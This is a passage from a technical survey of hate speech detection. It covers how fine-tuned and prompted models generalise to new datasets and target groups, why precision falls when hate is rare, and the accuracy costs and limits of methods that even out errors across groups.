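Fine-tuned models usually did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, but still better than prompted models. The fine-tuned model had the higher AUC in 90 of 96 comparisons across eight language models, three training sets and four unseen test sets. Three of the six exceptions involved Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain, which scored 0.52 on HateCheck, little better than chance. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.95 on HateCheck after training on the same posts, so the training data alone can't explain Mistral's low score.

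These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers fine-tuned pretrained checkpoints with a new classification head but prompted the instruction-trained versions of the same models. The results show only which way of building a detector ranked texts better.

A detector can rank texts well on a new platform and still flag far too many of them, because the developer chose its threshold on other data.

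Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting doesn't hold for small models like BERT. After training on HateXplain, BERT averaged 0.69 on the other four datasets, while a prompted Gemma 3 12B averaged 0.80. A developer who expects unfamiliar text may do better with a large prompted model than with a small fine-tuned one.

The checklist beat zero-shot prompting in most tests. Splitting up the question was only part of the reason, because the checklist prompts also include examples and an explanation of each criterion, which the zero-shot prompt lacks. The checklist's average on unseen datasets was higher than the fine-tuned model's in 8 of 24 cases. It was never higher in the eight cases where the model was fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and broadest of the three training sets.

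*xList-Hate* makes a stronger case for the checklist by using relative AUC, which is a detector's AUC on other datasets divided by its AUC on its own dataset. A detector can therefore get a high relative AUC by doing poorly on its own dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B and Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist's relative AUC was 110% and the fine-tuned model's was 99.5%, yet the fine-tuned model had the higher AUC on every dataset. The highest relative AUC, 194%, came from a DeBERTa model with an AUC of 0.15 on its own dataset. That model usually ranked harmless posts above hateful ones, perhaps because the labels were swapped.

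### Why precision collapses when hate is rare

All of these test sets contain far more hate than a platform does. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested detectors on a realistic mix of hateful and other tweets. They sampled from everything posted publicly on Twitter over 24 hours in September 2022, in eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, and native speakers labeled 540,000 of the tweets. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful.

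If a share $\pi$ of texts is hateful, a detector's precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half hateful, 94% of its flags are correct. On the Twitter sample, with the same error rates, about 4% are correct. For half of its flags to be correct on that sample, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.23%.

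The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If 1% of tweets about one group and 0.1% of tweets about another are hateful, this detector's precision is 14% for the first and under 2% for the second, even though its error rates are the same for both. Equal false positive rates therefore don't guarantee that moderators' queues are equally accurate for every group.

Tonneau and colleagues tested popular open classifiers, Perspective, and a prompted GPT-5.1, without training any of them on the sample. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which averages precision over all cut-offs and would be about 0.003 for a random ranking. Perspective was the best supervised system in 11 of the 12 samples, but its average precision ranged from 0.31 for French to 0.02 for Turkish, and was 0.11 for English. The Turkish result is probably not due to unclear labels or unusually little hate,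 because annotators agreed more on Turkish tweets than on those in any other language and found more hateful tweets in Turkish than in English.

GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate only at very low precision, so using a prompted model didn't solve the problem. It may have lost some precision by following its prompt correctly, because the prompt also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators followed Twitter's policy, which covers direct attacks and incitement to violence. GPT-5.1 is also a different model from the ones behind the classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

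The classifiers' most common false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, which made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores. Other false alarms quoted hate or depended on context. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, so a platform could still use the ranking to choose which tweets to send to human moderators.

A representative sample is less useful for measuring errors by target group. At a prevalence of 0.29%, a random sample of 30,000 tweets contains only about 87 hateful ones, an average of about nine for each of ten groups.

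### Leaving out a target group

Two older experiments removed groups rather than datasets. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built a separate collection of texts for each of ten groups. Each collection drew its hateful texts equally from the same four datasets, so differences between datasets couldn't be mistaken for differences between groups. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on one group's collection at a time and tested it on all ten. The table covers six of the groups and shows F1 for hateful texts.

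| Trained on hate against | Women | LGBTQ+ people | Black people | Asian people | Muslims and Arabs | Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.1 | 57.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 29.1 | 72.4 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 20.3 |
| Black people | 28.6 | 23.9 | 78.2 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| Asian people | 24.9 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 71.5 | 35.9 | 39.4 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 30.1 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 77.0 | 57.3 |
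| Jews | 14.3 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 79.9 |

Across all ten groups, F1 averaged 69 when the training and test groups matched and 32 when they didn't. Since 30% of the texts were hateful, flagging every text would score 46, and only 10 of the 90 mismatched pairs did better. The detectors mostly failed by missing hateful texts. The detector trained on antisemitism caught fewer than one in ten hateful texts about women, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones.

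Transfer between groups can work much better in one direction than the other. A detector trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs had an F1 of 57.3 on hate against Jews, but one trained on hate against Jews had an F1 of only 25.5 on hate against Muslims and Arabs. Training on hate against women worked better for detecting hate against men (58.6) than training on hate against men did (47.2), probably in part because the collection about women had 15 times as many training texts. But size doesn't explain everything, because the detector trained on the small collection about men did better on most other groups than the one trained on nearly six times as many texts about LGBTQ+ people.

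The pattern was clearer for whole categories. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, a detector trained on hate about race had an F1 of 73.7 on religion, close to the 78.5 of a detector trained on religion. On gender and sexuality it reached only 41.8, compared with 70.9 for a detector trained on that category. The race detector may have done well on religion partly because texts that fit both categories went into both datasets, and haters often treat Jews or Muslims as a race.

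Vocabulary is a likely reason for the failures. The words most typical of each collection included "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims, "gas" and "oven" for Jews, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A model that has learned to recognise hate by such words has few cues to use when the target changes. The social power of the target mattered less. Training on hate against marginalised groups gave an F1 of 61.3 on hate against dominant ones such as men and Christians, slightly higher than training on hate against the dominant groups.

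Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller loss in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*. They used only HateXplain, so every post had the same kind of label, and kept only posts about exactly one of three categories: race, religion or sexual orientation. The models classified posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Macro F1 averaged 0.48 on the category used for training and 0.45 on the other two.

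The small gap isn't strong evidence that detectors handle new targets well. The researchers used a small network without a pretrained language model, and some classes had as few as 170 posts, so performance was poor even on targets the network was trained on. The amount of training data mattered more than whether its category matched the test data. The network trained on race, which had the most posts, scored 0.52 on religion and 0.50 on sexual orientation, while the networks trained on those categories scored 0.47 and 0.42.

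Adding paraphrases of the training posts, made by translating them into another language and back, didn't close the gap. Unlabelled posts about the missing category helped more. In the best method, the model labels those posts itself and then trains on its most confident guesses. The score on the missing category averaged 0.50 with this method, compared with 0.475 for the best version without such posts. The method can backfire if the guesses are wrong, and one model came to treat the phrase "hate jews" as evidence that a post wasn't hateful.

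A larger, newer model has a related weakness. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to find threats in real posts, where certain expressions mostly appear with certain groups. When they tested it on artificial posts that combine every expression equally often with every target, its F1 fell from 73.8 to 56.6. The model had learned which expressions usually appear with which groups, along with the meaning of the threats. Odd wording in the artificial posts probably isn't the main cause of the drop, because a model trained on them scored 76.1 on similar posts and 73.0 on the real ones.

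This suggests that a detector needs training on hostile expressions aimed at many groups, even if the developer cares most about one. Zhang and colleagues' results with machine-written texts support this. For groups that detectors handled badly, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on that group alone.

None of these experiments shows whether a prompted model would do better than a fine-tuned one on a group missing from the fine-tuning data. DistilBERT can't usefully classify hate from a prompt, and Ludwig's network had no earlier version to prompt. Researchers could use HIPPO's design to test this by removing every text about one group, such as disabled people, from all 36 datasets and comparing the resulting model with the original Qwen on that group. They would first have to find those texts, including those in datasets without target labels.

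## Reducing uneven errors and what it costs in accuracy

Developers can try to even out a classifier's errors across groups by changing its training data, its loss function or its outputs. Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, which barely lowered the AUC. MinDiff and FRAPPÉ narrowed the gaps between groups on PaLM 2 without a severe loss in performance. Other methods lower overall accuracy by a point or two. To judge whether that reduction is worth accepting, a developer first needs to know how much the gaps vary by chance.

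### How much fairness varies by chance

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in *Your fairness may vary* by fine-tuning 14 pretrained models on two datasets. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million weights, to DeBERTa-large, with 400 million. One dataset was the competition version of Civil Comments, with 1.4 million training comments. The other was HateXplain, with 15,383 training posts, where they merged the hateful and offensive classes into one toxic class.

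Their groups are broader than those in most of the studies above. They compared comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, and did the same for race and for gender, which here includes sexual orientation. Their equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate, therefore shows whether error rates change when a comment mentions religion, but not whether Muslims fare worse than Christians.

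The models had similar balanced accuracy, but their equalised odds differences varied by 10 percentage points on Civil Comments and 15 on HateXplain. Larger models tended to be slightly fairer, but size accounted for only about 13% of the variation in equalised odds difference on Civil Comments (correlation −0.36) and 4% on HateXplain (−0.19). The models also differ in design and pretraining data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

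Baldini and colleagues also trained each model 11 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training comments and the starting weights of the classification head. On HateXplain, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 79% and 80%, while its equalised odds difference for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points. On Civil Comments, the seed changed the difference by up to 5 points. The variation is probably larger on HateXplain partly because only 468 of its test posts mention religion, so a few changed predictions have a large effect.

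In a comparison based on one training run, a difference due to chance can therefore look like an effect of fine-tuning, LoRA or a fairness method. Because results vary between runs, developers also have a simple way to reduce uneven errors: train several versions and keep the fairest of those that are about equally accurate. They would need to check the chosen version on new comments, because it may have done well on the first test by luck.

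On Civil Comments, the equalised odds difference kept shrinking with more training data, even after accuracy had levelled off. A developer who stops collecting data when accuracy stops rising could miss this improvement. On HateXplain, accuracy was still rising when all the training data was used, and the equalised odds difference went up and down without a clear trend.

Developers can't notice any of this unless they measure fairness. In a 2026 review of 56 studies, only 20 (35.7%) fully evaluated it.

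### Adjusting the outputs

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Baldini and colleagues also tried correcting the fine-tuned models' outputs. The simplest of their three methods changes the score cut-off for all comments. The second, from Hardt and colleagues, randomly reverses some of the models' decisions, with probabilities chosen for each group so that the error rates match. It doesn't allow partial correction. The third, the Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores before the cut-off is applied and lets the developer set how large a gap between groups to allow.

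The Fair Score Transformer generally gave the best trade-offs. For religion on Civil Comments, it could halve BERT's equalised odds difference while lowering accuracy by about 2%. It took a minute or two to run, even on the larger dataset. Changing only the cut-off sometimes helped on Civil Comments but not on HateXplain.

The table shows BERT's equalised odds differences on Civil Comments, in percentage points, before and after this correction. The researchers applied the correction only to the three broad categories and then checked the groups within them.

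| Comments that mention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 18 | 8 |
| Christians | 10 | 3 |
| Jews | 6 | 6 |
| Muslims | 20 | 11 |
| Any race | 10 | 9 |
| White people | 12 | 11 |
| Black people | 13 | 11 |
| Any gender or sexual orientation | 10 | 5 |
| Women | 12 | 7 |
| Men | 13 | 7 |
| LGBT people | 15 | 15 |

The correction made no group's figure worse. It nearly halved the difference for women and men but did not change it for LGBT people, who had the largest difference in their category. A developer who checked only the broad category would conclude that the problem had halved. The figures don't show whether the remaining differences come from false alarms or missed abuse.

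### Training for the worst group

Instead of correcting a finished model, developers can change what training minimises. The ordinary loss weights each group by its share of the comments. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

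Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $n_g$ for the number of comments in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss on one comment. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it at every training step:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h}q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

$L_g$ is the group's current average loss, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01 and two groups' losses stay at 1.0 and 0.2. After 100 steps, the first group's weight relative to the second's has more than doubled, so training concentrates on the first.

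Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because even the worst group's training loss is close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

The *WILDS* benchmark, whose 16 groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments about eight identities, includes results for DistilBERT on Civil Comments.

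| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO with two groups, toxic and non-toxic | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO with four groups, also split by mention of black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points and lowered average accuracy by about 2. Almost all of the gain came from grouping comments only by whether they were toxic, without using identity. Toxic comments are rare, so ordinary training gives them little weight and the classifier misses many of them, whichever identity group they concern. Adding information about one identity raised worst-group accuracy by less than another point, which is within the variation between runs.

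Using all eight identities is harder because standard group DRO assigns each comment to one group, but comments often mention several. In Baldini and colleagues' test data, 40% of the comments that mention men also mention women. Even at 70% worst-group accuracy, the classifier gets three in ten of that group's comments wrong.

### Equal accuracy for two groups of authors

Another option is to penalise the gap itself. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) did this for groups of tweet authors in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*. They used the Davidson tweets and again inferred each author's group from dialect. On these tweets, a BERT classifier was 90.4% accurate for white authors and 84.5% accurate for African American authors. Their classifier is a probe, because they froze BERT and trained only the classification layer.

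Accuracy changes in jumps as verdicts flip, so training can't minimise an accuracy gap directly. The researchers replaced it with group accuracy parity, or GAP, which is the squared difference between the two groups' losses:

$$\text{GAP}=\big(\text{WCE}_{g=1}-\text{WCE}_{g=0}\big)^2$$

WCE is a cross-entropy loss that gives more weight to the rarer label. GAP is zero whenever the two losses are equal, even if both are high, so training has to combine it with the ordinary loss.

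The table shows the results for the Davidson tweets and for the *WILDS* comments that mention men or women. The smaller group is African American authors in the first dataset and comments about men in the second.

| | Overall accuracy | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets, ordinary loss | 88.8% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| Davidson tweets, with GAP | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 0.1 |
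| *WILDS*, ordinary loss | 84.7% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 3.9 |
| *WILDS*, with GAP | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 0.3 |

On the Davidson tweets, GAP lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points for African American authors and fell by 3.0 points for white authors. On *WILDS*, it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 points. Another loss function, designed to equalise recall, had about the same overall accuracy but left larger gaps between groups than GAP did, at 1.0 and 1.8 points.

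Equal losses don't guarantee equal accuracy, although Gupta and colleagues argue that minimising GAP also minimises the accuracy gap. Confident mistakes add more to the loss, so ten wrong predictions in which the right label had a probability of 0.1 add about as much as 25 in which it had a probability of 0.4. GAP closed the accuracy gap on these two datasets, but it might not on others.

Accuracy itself is also a problematic target. Annotators labelled all but 302 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English toxic, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would be about 97% accurate on these tweets. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, false alarms can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of the 15.5% error rate on these tweets. Most of the errors must therefore be tweets labelled toxic that the classifier let through.

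The low accuracy for African American authors is thus a different problem from the one Sap and colleagues found, which was too many false alarms. Raising that accuracy almost certainly means flagging more of these authors' tweets. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic labels may be biased but leave correcting them to other work.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off curve

The weight on the fairness term determines how much accuracy is lost. Developers seldom know which trade-off they want until they have seen the options, so Gupta and colleagues trained a second network to produce a classifier's parameters for any fairness weight. The resulting classifiers form a Pareto front, a set in which improving either fairness or accuracy means losing some of the other. Producing five classifiers this way took about 260 minutes, compared with 500 minutes to train the five separately.

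*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier version of the study with a slightly different loss, and it reports three points on the curve for BERT. The accuracy figures appear to come from the training tweets.

| Setting | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap between dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 92.0% | 6.1 |
| Equal weight | 91.8% | 1.8 |
| Fairness only | 91.5% | 0.1 |

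Giving up 0.3 points of accuracy closed 70% of the gap, and giving up about as much again closed almost all the rest.

In the earlier version, the false positive rate on test tweets in African American English fell from 13.3% to 8.8% between the first setting and the last, while the rate on other test tweets rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The test set has only about 60 harmless tweets in African American English, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tweets. False positives among the 770 or so other harmless tweets rose from about 36 to 56, so the total increased even though the two rates became more equal.

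### Methods that claim no loss of accuracy

Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, claim to avoid the trade-off by correcting only the inputs that need it. A small detector inside the model estimates whether an input belongs to the minority group. If the detector's score is high enough, the model switches on a LoRA adapter. The adapter is trained to make the model's activations for minority examples similar to those for majority examples with the same label, and to keep them apart from those for examples with a different label. All other inputs go through the original model.

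Zhou and colleagues prove that overall accuracy doesn't fall if

$$\frac{\text{TPR}_D}{\text{FPR}_D}\;\ge\;\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy the majority would lose}}{\text{accuracy the minority would gain}}$$

Here $p$ is the minority's share of the data, $\text{TPR}_D$ is the share of minority inputs that switch on the adapter, and $\text{FPR}_D$ is the share of majority inputs that wrongly do so. The losses and gains are those from applying the adapter to every input. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the data and would gain 6 points, while the majority would lose 2. The right-hand side is then 3, so a detector that switches on the adapter for 75% of minority inputs may do so for at most 25% of majority inputs.

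This condition requires the gains to outweigh the losses, but it doesn't prove that they will. Zhou and colleagues argue that they will, based on what the training should achieve. The formula also assumes that the adapter helps or harms the inputs that trigger it as much as it would the rest of their group. The condition can hold even if accuracy falls for the majority, as long as the minority gains enough to make up for it.

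The experiments support the claim better than the proof does. The table shows results for celebrity photographs and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Photographs, overall | Photographs, worst group | Sentences, overall | Sentences, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 94.0% | 87.4% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
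| FairNet, some group labels | 95.9% | 86.5% | 82.6% | 76.5% |
| FairNet, all group labels | 95.9% | 88.2% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

With all the labels, FairNet matched or slightly beat group DRO for the worst group, without losing 1.8 points of overall accuracy as group DRO did. But unlike group DRO, this version also needs to know the true group of every new input. The version with partial labels is a fairer comparison, and it did slightly worse than group DRO for the worst group. When Zhou and colleagues removed the detector and applied the adapter to every input, overall accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points, so correcting only some inputs seems to protect accuracy.

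FairNet was applied to BERT on the hate speech dataset HateXplain, first to correct for race and then for gender. Overall accuracy stayed between 79.6% and 79.8%, while the equalised odds difference fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 points for gender.

The results for DistilBERT are less reassuring. For gender, its equalised odds difference fell from 11.3 to 7.4 points and its recall gap from 13.0 to 2.0, but the gap in how often it flagged posts about women and men rose from 7.4 to 12.9. The equalised odds difference was initially smaller than the recall gap, so it can't be the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate, and is presumably their average. If so, the gap in false positive rates grew from about 9.6 to 12.8 points. The correction would then have made false alarms more uneven while making missed hate more even, although accuracy and the equalised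 odds difference both improved.

Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) make a second claim of this kind in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. In their setting, one party holds the task labels and another holds the group labels, and the two exchange only LoRA adapters. Their best method trains one adapter to recognise the group, then trains the task adapter with a penalty meant to keep it from using the same information. They report less bias with equal or better performance, but they tested it only on photographs of faces. The penalty as printed would push the two adapters to align rather than stay independent, which is probably a misprint.

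These results show that a fairness correction need not lower overall accuracy, though some kinds of error may not become more even and some groups may be worse off.

### Gaps that separate thresholds can close

Some gaps arise because the classifier scores everything about a group too high. Suppose harmless comments about group A have scores with an average of 0 and hateful ones have an average of 2, both following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For group B, the model adds 0.8 to every score. With a threshold of 1 for both groups, the error rates are:

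| | Harmless comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Group B, threshold 1 | 42% | 4% |
| Group B, threshold 1.8 | 16% | 16% |

A separate threshold for group B makes the error rates equal. It also raises B's balanced accuracy from 77% to 84% and leaves group A unaffected, so there is no trade-off between equal error rates and accuracy here. The first version of Perspective had this kind of problem with the word "homosexual" in template sentences.

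A platform that uses separate thresholds for different groups has to know which group each comment is about. Researchers usually get this information from human annotations, but a live system would need a second classifier, which would make its own mistakes. The platform also needs a rule for comments about several groups with different thresholds.

Separate thresholds can't help when the classifier ranks comments about a group badly. Suppose hateful comments about B have an average score of 1 rather than 2, while harmless ones average 0. If both errors count equally, the best threshold flags 31% of harmless comments and misses 31% of hateful ones. Moving it reduces one error but increases the other. The remedy is better training data or a better model, as with Perspective and short comments about gay people.

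Enforcing equalised odds in this situation can make A worse off without helping B. If both error rates for B stay at 31%, both rates for A must rise from 16% to 31%. The method of Hardt and colleagues could do this by randomly reversing 22% of the verdicts on comments about A. Group DRO's objective doesn't favour this, because making the better-served group worse off doesn't lower the worst group's loss.

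### Conflicts that training cannot remove

Another conflict arises when hate is more common in comments about one group than another. A classifier then can't have equal precision, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates for both groups unless it makes no false alarms or catches no hate at all. In a 2017 paper on predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Alexandra Chouldechova showed this with the formula

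$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of comments that are hateful. It is a rearrangement of the earlier formula for precision. Suppose precision is 80% and the false negative rate is 20% for both groups, with 1,000 comments about each.

| | Group with 10% hateful comments | Group with 30% hateful comments |
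|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 100 | 300 |
| Hateful comments caught | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless comments in total | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

In both groups, four out of five flags are correct and the classifier catches four out of five hateful comments. But a harmless comment about the second group is almost four times as likely to be flagged as one about the first. Neither more data nor a different loss function can remove this difference while the other two measures stay equal across the groups.

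A better classifier can make the difference smaller in absolute terms. With precision of 95% and a false negative rate of 5%, the false positive rates would be 0.6% and 2.1%. Their ratio would still be 3.9, because it depends only on how common hate is in each group:

$$\frac{\text{FPR}_2}{\text{FPR}_1}=\frac{\pi_2/(1-\pi_2)}{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}$$

A developer can instead equalise both error rates and accept unequal precision. If the false positive rate were 2.2% and the false negative rate 20% for both groups, precision would be 80% for the first group and 94% for the second.

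Accuracy parity, the goal of GAP, can conflict with equal error rates for the same reason. On the Davidson tweets, a classifier that missed 15% of toxic tweets and flagged 5% of harmless ones in both dialects would be 85.3% accurate on African American English tweets and 87.5% accurate on the others. The gap of about 2 points would come only from the different shares of tweets labelled toxic in the two sets.

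In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that refer to gay people are toxic, compared with 14% of those that refer to women. Because of this difference, a classifier with equal precision and recall for both groups would have a false positive rate 2.4 times as high for comments about gay people. An auditor needs each group's precision, recall and share of toxic comments to tell whether such a ratio comes from the classifier treating comments about gay people worse or from the mix of comments.
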